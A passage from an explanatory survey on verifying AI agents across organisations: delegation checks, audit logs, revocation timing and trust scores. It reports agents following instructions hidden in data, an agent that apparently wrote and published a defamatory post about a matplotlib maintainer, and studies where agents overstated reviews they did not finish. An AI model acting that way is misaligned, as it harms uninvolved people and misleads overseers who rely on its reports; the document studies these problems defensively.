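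The signature, certificate and configuration checks stopped every attack aimed at them because ordinary code made the decision before the model saw the request. The permission rules did less well because each one applies only if the agent makes the exact call that the rule covers. Some models, for example, left out the transaction number that the software needed to recognise a repeat. Attack types that no check addressed also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs, so the apparent decline for insider exports is probably noise, and the apparent gain for agents told to disregard their role may be too.

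For a relying party, the most worrying row is the one for instructions hidden in data. An agent that follows such instructions has a genuine key, a valid certificate and the right configuration, and it may be acting within its permissions. If a poisoned web page led the company's agent to buy three years of cloud service, and the delegation allowed three years, the provider would see nothing wrong. The average is about half, but results varied widely between models. With no checks running, two of the five never stopped the attack, while another stopped it 93% of the time.

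Agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), over 90 trials in each condition. The checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond.

These results may not fully carry over to real organisations. Four of the five models were small and, by late 2026, old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two open models with seven and eight billion parameters. The fifth, DeepSeek-Chat, is much larger. A newer model might refuse more attacks by itself, or might be better at getting around a permission rule. Software errors removed some trials, leaving 72 baseline trials for each of two types and 67 for a third, and the judges may have scored some empty replies in other runs. Four of the judges were also models under test, though the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

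The bigger problem for outsiders is that the whole simulation ran as a single process, so no signature crossed a network between organisations that distrusted each other. In the tests, an organisation also checked the configuration of its own agent, whereas the cloud provider would want to check the company's. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that lets the receiving organisation check the caller, but they did not use it to produce their results.

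In the released package, the computer that hosts the calling agent writes the report on what the agent is running. If an intruder replaces the model on an otherwise uncompromised computer, the report will reveal the change. But a dishonest deployer could report the approved model while running another. The configuration check therefore protects both the deployer and the provider against intruders, but gives the provider much less protection against the deployer. Security chips that measure what a computer is running could narrow this gap, but Nguyen and Husain did not build that part. Even a truthful report would show only that the agent matches what its deployer approved, and the deployer may have approved bad instructions.

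### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Nguyen and Husain's design assumes that organisations want others to recognise their agents. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, in February 2026 had no such organisation behind it. Shambaugh wrote a series of posts about what he could find out.

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) noted that its GitHub profile had a row of crustacean emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, then used a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, to collect the times of its public GitHub activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it does not identify who set the software up.

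Shambaugh asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. Anyone who said it was theirs had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Like a digital signature, this test could show that someone controlled the agent without revealing their name.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switching between models from several providers, which meant no single AI company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator could evidently post to the agent's blog, which suggests control of it, but Shambaugh still considered the person unverifiable.

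The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. When the agent mentioned comments it had received, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent posted it. If this account is true, the agent was authorised to publish blog posts, and a signed delegation token would have passed every check even though the post defamed someone.

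The operator also shared the file of instructions that gave the agent its personality. The instructions told the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down, but not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how tame they were. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. A configuration check against a fixed hash would have failed the first time the agent edited the file. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history to find out whether the operator or the agent wrote those lines, and a signed record of every version might have settled this.

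Without such a history, Shambaugh had to weigh indirect evidence, including the different apostrophe styles in the operator's post and the agent's. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one careful person's estimates, and they rely partly on statements from the operator, who had an obvious reason to play down their own role.

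The proposed ID schemes probably wouldn't have helped Shambaugh much. Matplotlib could demand credentials from anyone submitting code, but not from the author of a blog post. Chan and colleagues leave open how to identify agents that people run for themselves. They suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites automatically, but those certificates show that someone controls a web address, not who that person is. A platform that hosts an agent's account is better able to link the agent to a person. Shambaugh wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding operators liable, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

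Shambaugh eventually got a partial explanation, but it was anonymous, so he could do little except ask the operator to shut the agent down. The GitHub account is no longer active, but Shambaugh notes that the operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

### Traceability and the privacy of people who use agents

Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and the law all assume that people can trace an action to an individual, and that one person with a hundred untraceable agents could harm thousands of others. But most people who use agents are not harming others this way, and a scheme that traces every agent would trace them too.

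Chan and colleagues list several risks of agent IDs. The times and details of an agent's activity might be enough to identify its user. Websites could use an agent's ID to track it across visits, much as they use cookies to track people now. Somebody could steal the database that links IDs to names, or a government could demand it. Services might also rank users and turn some away unfairly. If attackers learned to forge IDs, innocent people could face accusations they couldn't rebut, so Chan and colleagues advise investigators never to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

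How much others learn about the user depends heavily on the technical design. In the system that South and colleagues propose, the company that confirms a user's login could see which services the user's agent visits and build a profile of the user. Giving the agent a different pseudonym for each service would reduce this, as would credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. The cloud provider, for example, needs to know that the deploying company authorised a renewal of up to twelve months, but rarely which employee asked for it.

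A sensible compromise for most agents is to make them traceable without publicly naming their users. Chan and colleagues sketch how this might work for an agent that makes scam phone calls. The telephone company records the agent's ID with each call, and when victims complain, investigators obtain the deployer's logs, with a warrant if necessary. The people called never see the user's name, and no one else sees it unless there is a complaint.

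How much this helps a victim depends on who can order disclosure and how quickly. Shambaugh had the time and expertise to write a public rebuttal on the day of the attack, but most people would not. A procedure fast enough to help them could also let a company quickly unmask a critic whose agent had posted an honest bad review. An independent body would therefore have to review the evidence before releasing a name, and do so within days to be of much use.

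The case for requiring IDs is strongest where an agent can do a lot of damage. Chan and colleagues give large financial transactions and services for contacting people as examples. They would let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a restricted rate. This approach is hard to apply to blog posts, because publishing one is usually harmless and nobody can tell beforehand which post will damage someone's reputation.

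Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked, found clues to the operator's location and demographic background but chose not to publish them because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. The operator's remaining privacy therefore depended partly on Shambaugh's restraint.

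## Evidence that an outside party can check

An outsider can know whose agent acted without knowing what it did. The usual evidence of what it did is the agent's log, which one side of the dispute normally controls, as in the cloud renewal.

*Hearsay* (2026) reports that in all sixteen agent-building frameworks its researchers audited, only the software that runs the agent writes the record of the agent's work. The researchers also gave AI models and a panel of people the records of agents working on fourteen tasks. Some of these readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best of them noticed only half of the alterations that the researchers had made to the records.

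An agent's own summary of its work is weaker evidence than the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A company could unknowingly mislead the cloud provider by passing on such a report.

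### When one organisation's records are not enough

Many questions about an agent need no outside evidence. Li and Xia propose a test that applies to one specific claim at a time, such as "the agent had authority to order this renewal". The claim needs evidence, or rules for checking it, that work across organisations if three conditions hold:

1. The claim depends on evidence or authority from more than one trust domain.
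2. Somebody must check the claim or act on it without letting the producer control both the claim and the proof.
3. People must still be able to check or adjudicate the claim after a revocation, a failure, a conflict between records or a dispute.

The renewal meets all three conditions. The company holds the delegation, and the provider holds the record of what happened to its service. The provider has to act without simply taking the company's word. The matter may also come up again months later, after the company has replaced the system that confirmed its agent's permissions.

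By contrast, a claim about whether the agent followed the company's own spending policy does not meet the first condition. Li and Xia consider an outside auditor's review of a partial log borderline, because it depends on the audit's purpose and how much assurance the auditor will accept.

A claim could pass the test without a central register or public ledger if the organisations kept their own records and agreed on how to read and check them.

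### Six properties of evidence

When someone calls a log "verified", they may mean any of several things. Li and Xia separate six.

| Property | Meaning | In the cloud renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record comes from its stated issuer | The company did issue this log |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since its issue or capture | The company has not edited the entries |
| Agreed meaning | Both sides read the fields and units the same way | "Term: 3" means years to both |
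| Acceptability under a policy | The checker's own rules allow it to accept the claim | The provider accepts delegations from this department |
| Sufficiency | The evidence, with its gaps and conflicts, is enough for a particular decision | It may justify keeping the service running but not a claim for three years' fees |
| Legal effect | A law, contract or recognised adjudicator attaches a consequence | The company owes the money, or does not |

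Digital signatures and hashes mostly help with authenticity and integrity. Two parties can still read an authentic, intact record differently, as an example from Reid and colleagues shows. A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a record with the fields "coffee", "03-07-2026" and "18". The buyer's agent has ordered 18 bags for 7 March, while the supplier's agent has accepted an order for 18 crates for 3 July.

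### A genuine log with a missing email

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The firm supplies a signed, hash-chained log for March. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. The log passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account.

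The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. An outside party can't tell which from the log alone.

Zhao proves a general version of this point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so nobody can tell from it which one happened. Signing the log doesn't help, because nobody altered it. Only a record that somebody else wrote can reveal the third email.

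A genuine log can also contain events that never happened. An intruder who controls the agent's software can have it sign a false entry, which then looks trustworthy because the signature is valid. Li and Xia call this "evidence laundering". Zhao cites an experiment from the *Hearsay* project in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that the agent's software kept over its own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The experiment shows that a hash chain does not check whether a log is accurate or complete, though such a small number of planted errors can't tell us how often real logs are wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder that outsiders can verify, lists completeness as something its design does not attempt.

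The firm's claim is much easier to disprove than to support. In Zhao's case, a user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of approving it. If that server's log is complete, this email alone shows that the firm broke its written policy. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log to an approval.

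For another email, the firm had lost the server's log during a storage migration. Zhao calls that result undecidable, because a missing record of approval does not show that nobody approved. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that if a log has no field for approvals, nobody can use it to check a rule that requires them, however many other events it contains.

### Who should write the second record

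From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require AI systems in certain high-risk uses to be able to record events automatically. The same requirement will apply to AI in certain regulated products from August 2028. Zhao points out that the Act does not specify which records would settle a given claim, and recommends that each deployment have a named second writer of records for every important kind of action.

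It matters who that writer is. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the mail gateway and the approval server. This separation is useful to an internal auditor, who mainly wants to know whether the agent's own team is telling the truth, but an outsider could reasonably object that one company controls all three records.

The service that receives the agent's request is often a better choice to provide this evidence. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello in which the receiving service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. Signing and encrypting each receipt took only about half a millisecond of computing time in Figuera's tests.

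Receipts have weaknesses too. An agent leaves none if it avoids the services that issue them, a service could collude with the agent's operator, and whoever runs the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts, all of them valid. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Sello is mainly meant to help an owner check up on an agent that somebody else operates. In a dispute between the company and the cloud provider, a receipt from the provider is no more neutral than the company's log. The receipt is useful because the two records can be compared and neither side can rewrite both.

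### Permission withdrawn three seconds too late

Suppose the company withdraws its agent's permission just after the agent has placed the order:

- 9:14:02: the agent sends the order for a three-year renewal.
- 9:14:05: the company withdraws the agent's permission, and its software marks the order as blocked.
- 9:14:09: the provider checks the permission, finds it valid and renews the service.
- 9:14:30: the company's status service, which tells outsiders whether a permission still holds, publishes the withdrawal.

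The company's log now shows a blocked order, while the provider's log shows a completed renewal. Li and Xia discuss a conflict of this kind and propose a shared evidence record, which they call a trust-evidence envelope. It starts with a fixed description of the task, and each organisation then adds its own signed statements. Nobody can overwrite anyone else's statement, and a correction is a new entry that identifies what it corrects.

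| Part of the record | Who would write it | What it would hold here |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The company | The task, the parties, the version of the rules, and where to check status or object |
| Authority | Whoever delegated the task | What the agent could buy, within what limits and until when |
| Decisions | Each side | Why the company let the order out and why the provider accepted it |
| Execution | Each side | "Blocked" from the company, "renewed at 9:14:09" from the provider |
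| Status | The company's status service | Withdrawal effective at 9:14:05, published at 9:14:30 |
| Disclosure view | Whoever holds the evidence | What the provider may see, with a list of what the holder left out |
| Challenge and recovery | The objecting party, then whoever decides | The objection, the counter-evidence and the outcome |

If both sides accept the times, this record shows that the agent had permission when it placed the order but not when the provider acted on it, and that the provider could not have learned of the withdrawal from the status service. The renewal took effect, so "blocked" describes only an attempt by the company's software to stop it.

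The record has to preserve the permission's status at each moment, because someone who checked only the current status a month later would find just that the company had withdrawn it. It also needs trustworthy clocks, since an error of a few seconds could reverse the order of events. The company might also backdate its withdrawal to escape a bad deal. Figuera deals with a similar problem, a service that backdates receipts after someone has stolen its signing key, by relying on the time the public log received each entry. Publishing withdrawals in such a log would allow them to be dated the same way.

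The two sides could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about who pays, because they have not agreed whether a withdrawal takes effect when the company makes it or when the provider can find out about it. If it takes effect when the company makes it, at 9:14:05, the provider bears a loss it could not avoid, and companies have an incentive to claim that they had just withdrawn permission for any purchase they regret. Counting from publication seems the better default, because the company is the one that can shorten the delay. But the parties need to put the rule in their contract, since Li and Xia's record does not specify one.

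If the contract does not address the question, an adjudicator has to decide. Li and Xia use "adjudicator" to mean a person, institution or procedure that both sides recognise or that has legal authority. The adjudicator would also have to determine what the employee originally wanted, who was at fault for the 25-second delay, and whether cancelling the renewal is an adequate remedy. Naming an adjudicator in advance does not guarantee that it will be quick, independent or affordable.

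Li and Xia present only a design. They built no prototype and measured no costs. They propose testing the system with forged, missing and conflicting records, but nobody has yet reported running these tests.

Other projects address parts of the problem. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026) checks preserved copies of evidence offline, because the agents and services that held the evidence may no longer be available when a dispute arises. The checker in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) accepts only claims that the preserved evidence supports, so a stronger claim might require a receipt from the other side as well as the sender's signature.

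### Joint investigation under shared rules

Organisations that deal with each other regularly can agree on much of this before anything goes wrong. If they don't, according to Reid and colleagues, each organisation logs its own agents, but nobody can join the logs together to trace events from one organisation to another.

One recommendation is that members of a shared environment use a common identity system and a tamper-evident log that every member can verify. Each member would sign the portion covering its own agents. Signing does not prove that an action happened, but it makes it harder for the member to change its account later.

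Some of their other suggestions would create better evidence. Before closing a deal, both agents would send a structured acknowledgement of the terms. In the cloud renewal, this would have shown both sides "three years" while they could still object. The members' agreement would also set out whose reading of a disputed term prevails. Without that rule, each side can maintain that its own agent acted correctly, as the coffee buyer and supplier both could.

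Some harms do not show up in any one member's log. For example, if several sellers' agents each learn that rivals match price cuts and follow price rises, prices drift upwards even though the agents never communicate with each other. Assad and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, found that margins rose by roughly 36% in German petrol markets with two or three competing stations after those stations adopted pricing algorithms (which were not based on language models). Someone has to look at all the agents together to detect this. Reid and colleagues suggest that members report incidents to each other, share monitoring data, test their agents together and agree in advance on how they will respond to a data leak.

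Joint oversight of this kind works best when the members are the ones harmed. With price collusion, the members profit at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to report it. Reid and colleagues would therefore make the monitoring compulsory and let the marketplace suspend agents whose prices move together. But the marketplace may also earn more when prices are higher, and the customers have no role in the oversight. A regulator or an independent auditor with access to the pooled data would be a more convincing check.

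### When the coordinating company holds the records

Evidence can also end up with a company that has no formal responsibility for the outcome. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) consider general-purpose agents that take a customer's request and use other firms' specialised services to fulfil it. They distinguish the interface boundary, where the user makes the request and the agent assigns the work, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit.

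A specialised firm can quite easily hand its customer interface to a coordinating company, but it often remains responsible for the work. A lawyer, for instance, remains responsible for a court filing even if someone else's software found the citations. Evidence and review may move along with the interface, and the firm may discover only later that the coordinating company controls the records it needs to defend its work.

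Hydari and Muzaffar use supplier approval as one example. A company can buy a risk score from an outside service, but it remains responsible for deciding which suppliers to approve. If an employee tells a coordinating agent to reject any supplier with two late deliveries, the company has a purchasing rule that exists only in a prompt, with no owner, version history or tests. Hydari and Muzaffar call the accumulated burden of such rules "rule debt".

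A rejected supplier would ask the company for an explanation. But the firm that runs the coordinating agent, not the company, may hold the prompt, the list of services the agent called and the results they returned. The company can't reliably recreate these records by repeating the request, because the agent may take different steps each time.

Hydari and Muzaffar do not think this outcome is inevitable. They predict that when work takes a lot of time or money to verify, or the responsible organisation cannot transfer responsibility for it, that organisation will tend to keep control of the evidence and sign-off. For example, an audit firm might let outside software flag unusual invoices but keep control of the audit file and the final opinion. If an organisation does lose such records, they treat the loss as a mistake in how it divided the work between itself and the outside provider.

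The paper illustrates its theory but does not test it on data. The prediction also seems to assume that the responsible firm notices the risk in time and has enough bargaining power to insist on keeping its records. A small firm that gets most of its customers through one coordinating agent may not meet either condition. At a minimum, its contract should give it copies of the instructions, the calls and the results, because outsiders will come to it for answers and it will need those records to respond.

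### Trade secrets and personal data

Handing over more evidence also creates privacy and legal risks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a full record of an agent's work may contain health records, legally privileged material and financial details of people who had no part in that work. Showing that record to an auditor might break the same rules the company is trying to prove it followed.

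Commercial secrets raise a similar problem, and the evidence itself can include them. In Reid and colleagues' example, a company uses an agent to buy server hardware. If the agent proves that it is authorised to spend up to $20,000, the seller also learns how high it can push the price.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, offer a partial answer because they let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The buyer could use one to show that a price falls within its limit without disclosing the limit. It is harder to prove that an agent followed an instruction such as "get reasonable terms", or to cover a chain of delegations from several organisations. *Authorization Architectures* treats both as open research problems. Even a valid proof about a hidden record would not show that the record was complete.

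Organisations can sometimes share patterns instead of records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks jointly improved fraud detection without sharing customer data. This approach suits a search for trends, but a dispute over one renewal depends on the details of that renewal.

For most disputes, it is sensible to disclose evidence in stages. The cloud provider would routinely receive the limits that apply to its own service, the status of the permission and the outcome. If a dispute arose, an independent examiner could see the employee's request and the full sequence of steps, and report the findings to both sides. Li and Xia's disclosure view would help because it lists what the holder has left out, so the provider can at least argue that it needs more. The examiner should also decide what counts as a trade secret, because a company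 that decides this alone could withhold embarrassing evidence by calling it a trade secret.

Staged disclosure still requires someone to keep the full record until the dispute is over. Li and Xia warn that a detailed store of evidence can turn into a surveillance system, particularly if one operator holds it for many organisations. Deleting records sooner reduces that risk but also destroys evidence that someone may need later. One compromise is to delete routine records on a schedule and preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone files a challenge, although this doesn't help people who discover the harm after the records are deleted.

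The party that has to produce evidence may get little immediate benefit from it. A large cloud provider can refuse orders that lack the evidence it wants, but a small supplier negotiating with a big retailer's agent probably can't, and may have to accept whatever records the retailer chooses to keep.

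## Trust scores for agents and how well they track conduct

A cloud provider that receives thousands of orders a day from agents does not have time to examine the evidence about the agent behind each one, and most orders are too small to justify it. A trust score is supposed to save this work by summarising an agent's record in a number that the provider's software can read before it accepts an order.

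Whether a trust score helps depends on score divergence, the gap between what the score implies about an agent and how the agent behaves. If the score is too high, the provider accepts orders from the agent that it should have refused. If it is too low, a reliable agent loses business, and its deployer may never find out why.

### Identity, reputation, score and decision

A verified identity doesn't show how an agent has behaved. An agent's reputation is what other parties know or believe about its past conduct, and they may disagree. A trust score is one organisation's view of that conduct.

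The provider still has to decide for itself what to allow, based partly on what it could lose. It might let an agent with a score of 0.85 out of 1 read a price list, but ask a person to confirm a three-year order from the same agent. It might accept an order from an agent with no score because the customer has paid in advance.

### How a score falls from 100 to 69

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a scoring system for mobile phone networks, where one supplier's agents may rely on another supplier's software tools. If a tool starts giving bad advice, its supplier may notice and restrict it while other suppliers' agents keep using it because nobody has told them. The July 2026 proposal, by three Ericsson employees, would show each tool's score to everyone who uses the tool. The system scores only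 tools, but agents could be scored the same way.

Each kind of bad sign earns a penalty p between 0 and 100, and each penalty has a weight w. The weights add up to 1. The score is

100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …),

with a minimum of 0. In their example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update:

| Evidence | Penalty | Weight | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | | 0 | 100 |
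| Recommendations drift from the approved settings | 60 | 0.30 | 18 | 82 |
| Network performance falls after the tool's changes | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 72 |
| A further anomaly | 15 | 0.20 | 3 | 69 |

The default threshold for closer monitoring is 70, so at 69 the tool loses its trusted status but keeps working. It loses the power to change settings only if its score falls below 50 and it has already spent 24 hours under closer monitoring.

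The result depends heavily on earlier choices, such as the threshold. Sharma and colleagues suggest 85 for safety-critical services and 60 for less important ones. The tool would have lost its status at a score of 82 with a threshold of 85, but would still have it at 69 with a threshold of 60.

To avoid double counting, if two penalties stem from the same action on the same equipment within about a minute, only the larger one counts. The example doesn't apply this rule, but one bad recommendation could easily cause both the drift and the fall in performance. In that case the tool would lose 18 points and then 3, and its score would be 79, comfortably above the threshold.

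Adding penalties together also lets good conduct in one respect make up for bad conduct in another. Sharma and colleagues mention 15 points as a possible penalty for reaching into equipment outside a tool's authorised area. That penalty alone would lower the tool's score from 100 to 85, which many people would find too high for a tool that had exceeded its limits.

A tool can also lose points because a tool it depends on has lost them, even if its own conduct has not changed. If the other tool loses 18 points, the dependent tool loses 9. In a simulation, this method caught 91.7% of the tools that bad inputs or faults had affected, but 31.7% of the tools it restricted had not measurably deteriorated. Nobody has tried the system on a working network, and Sharma and colleagues describe their weights and thresholds as illustrative.

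In the example, the supplier of the tool also monitors and scores it. The other suppliers would learn about problems much sooner than they do now, but they would rely on a score from someone else's trust domain.

### Credit bureaus for agents

The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST; Hood, 2026) proposes having outside firms score agents, to avoid relying on a supplier's own score. It covers identity checks and trust scores for AGTP, a proposed protocol for communication between agents. Hood, who works for Nomotic, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual in June 2026. It is an early draft that the task force has not adopted as a standard, and it expires on 30 December 2026.

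Hood models his proposal on consumer credit. Bureaus such as Experian and Equifax collect records about a borrower from many lenders and turn them into scores using formulas they keep secret. Each lender picks a bureau and decides what score it requires. Hood would standardise how agents are identified, the format of evidence and how providers publish scores, but let each provider choose its own scoring formula. He invites the existing bureaus to take part alongside new firms.

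An agent's score would run from 0 to 1, where 0 means no trust and 0.5 means the provider has too little evidence either way. New agents would normally start between 0.40 and 0.60. The score is separate from the agent's identity tier, which records how strongly the identity of whoever is behind it has been verified. An agent in the top tier could have a score of 0.30 because it behaves badly, and one whose owner has given no proof of identity could have a score of 0.85.

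Before using a score, a relying party would check that the score is within the range and recent enough, that it comes from a recognised provider, and that the provider's digital signature is valid. Hood acknowledges that a careless or dishonest provider can still sign a wrong score.

He recommends accepting a score that is up to 24 hours old when an agent only wants to read something, 5 minutes old when it will change something on an outside system, and 30 seconds old when it is buying. Yet he lets providers wait up to 5 minutes between updates for agents that make transactions. A provider that updated this rarely would have a usable score for purchases only a tenth of the time. The timestamp also records only when the provider calculated the score. If the last evidence arrived a month ago, the provider can recompute the same score every minute and it will always look recent.

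Hood encourages providers to publish the components of a trust score. The agent in his example scores 0.95 for origins, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for past behaviour and 0.85 for compliance, and has no score yet for its reputation among other agents. Its overall score is 0.78, lower than the plain average of 0.825, which is allowed because providers can weight the components as they like. Hood wants to keep identity and conduct separate, but one component reflects how well someone has verified the agent's identity, so an agent could raise its score without behaving any better.

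Without a common formula, the same score from two providers may mean different things. An agent scored 0.8 by one provider might fail one order in fifty, while an agent given the same score by another might fail one in five. Hood recommends that providers publicly describe their methods, which would help, but he does not ask them to report how often agents with a given score later fail. A relying party would learn much more about score divergence from that figure than from a list of weights.

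Hood leaves several matters to later versions:

- how an agent moves from one identity tier to another, and what happens if its owner loses the web domain that proved its identity;
- how to combine scores from several providers, and how providers would work together;
- how to send an updated score without reissuing the agent's whole identity document;
- how to calculate the components for past behaviour and compliance.

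The last of these is the most important, since most relying parties want to know about past behaviour. The draft also has no procedure for disputing a score. Hood mentions that credit bureaus have such procedures, but a deployer whose agent received an unfair score would have only whatever recourse the provider chose to offer. The model depends on relying parties being willing to leave an inaccurate provider, and the record of credit ratings gives some reason to doubt that competition is enough to keep scores accurate.

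### An open registry with 170,000 agents

ERC-8004 is a protocol that lets anyone register an agent on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and lets almost anyone post feedback about it. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects all the registrations and feedback on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

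By then the registry listed 173,473 agents, but most were placeholders. Only a small minority had a valid registration file that declared at least one service.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
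| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues argue that an average of this feedback can serve as a trust score only if four conditions hold:

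1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few hostile ratings cannot move the average wherever the attacker wants.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They found that none of the four held. The protocol's specification does warn against averaging everyone's feedback, and leaves it to other services to filter the feedback and compute better scores. But according to Xiong and colleagues, the reviewer-reputation systems it envisages do not yet exist, and better calculations cannot make worthless feedback useful.

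**Scale.** Reviewers can post almost any number under any label. Some rate agents out of 100, some record yes or no as 1 or 0, and others post an agent's revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 records were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. A simple average could therefore combine a quality rating of 90 with revenue of $1,600. Averaging only feedback with the same label doesn't fully solve this. Of the 19 records on Ethereum labelled "review", half were 4 or less but a quarter were 86 or more, apparently because some reviewers were marking out of 5 and others out of 100.

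**Resistance to hostile ratings.** The registry accepts ratings so large that a single one can move any agent's average to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

Limiting ratings to a maximum would stop this particular attack. An owner could still post many top ratings from other accounts. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of top ratings needed to reach a target t is

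k = n(t − m) / (max − t), rounded up.

Suppose an agent's ten ratings average 80 out of 100 and its owner wants an average of 90. The number of new ratings of 100 needed is k = 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10. The old ratings add up to 800 and the new ones to 1,000, and 1,800 divided by 20 is 90. Reaching an average of 95 would take thirty new ratings of 100. An agent with a thousand ratings would need a thousand more to get from 80 to 90, so a long record offers some protection.

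Few agents have a trust score. Where reviewers appeared to be rating out of 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Lowering a competitor's score can be just as easy, since a single zero would reduce an average of 95 across ten ratings to about 86.

**Real interactions.** Almost no feedback included proof of payment or a link to a task. Because reviewers might have used an agent without attaching proof, Xiong and colleagues also checked payment histories on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that the agents' usual payment system uses, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the other reviewers may have used a free service or paid another way, but a relying party cannot tell them apart from those who never used the agent.

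Posting one rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating. That is a small sum, and past payments are only a rough guide to what a manipulator could gain. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score. The low cost of ratings would matter far more if these agents started handling large sums.

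### Whether shared funding proves common control

The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but it checks only the account that posts the rating, so the owner can open another account and rate the agent from there. Multiple accounts that look independent but that one party controls are called Sybil identities.

To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to the account that first sent it money, and flagged reviewers who shared a source, including a source on another blockchain. They then recalculated the scores without the flagged reviewers' feedback. Many agents had no feedback left.

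Shared funding is a reasonable ground for suspicion but not proof. Thousands of unrelated people use the same cryptocurrency exchange, and their new accounts may all receive their first money from its account. Xiong and colleagues excluded funding sources that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but an exchange can pay customers from an ordinary account. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees would create the same pattern.

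In some groups, other evidence makes common control very likely. One operator on Base funded 80 accounts, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. Of these accounts, 79 were never used again, and 56 followed the same sequence of transactions throughout. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three quarters of the chain's total.

Common control doesn't always mean an attempt to promote an agent, either. Most of those 21,863 records gave a score of 70, and someone promoting an agent would probably give a higher one. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged feedback typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some flagged feedback may come from automated testing services, or from people posting in bulk for some other reason.

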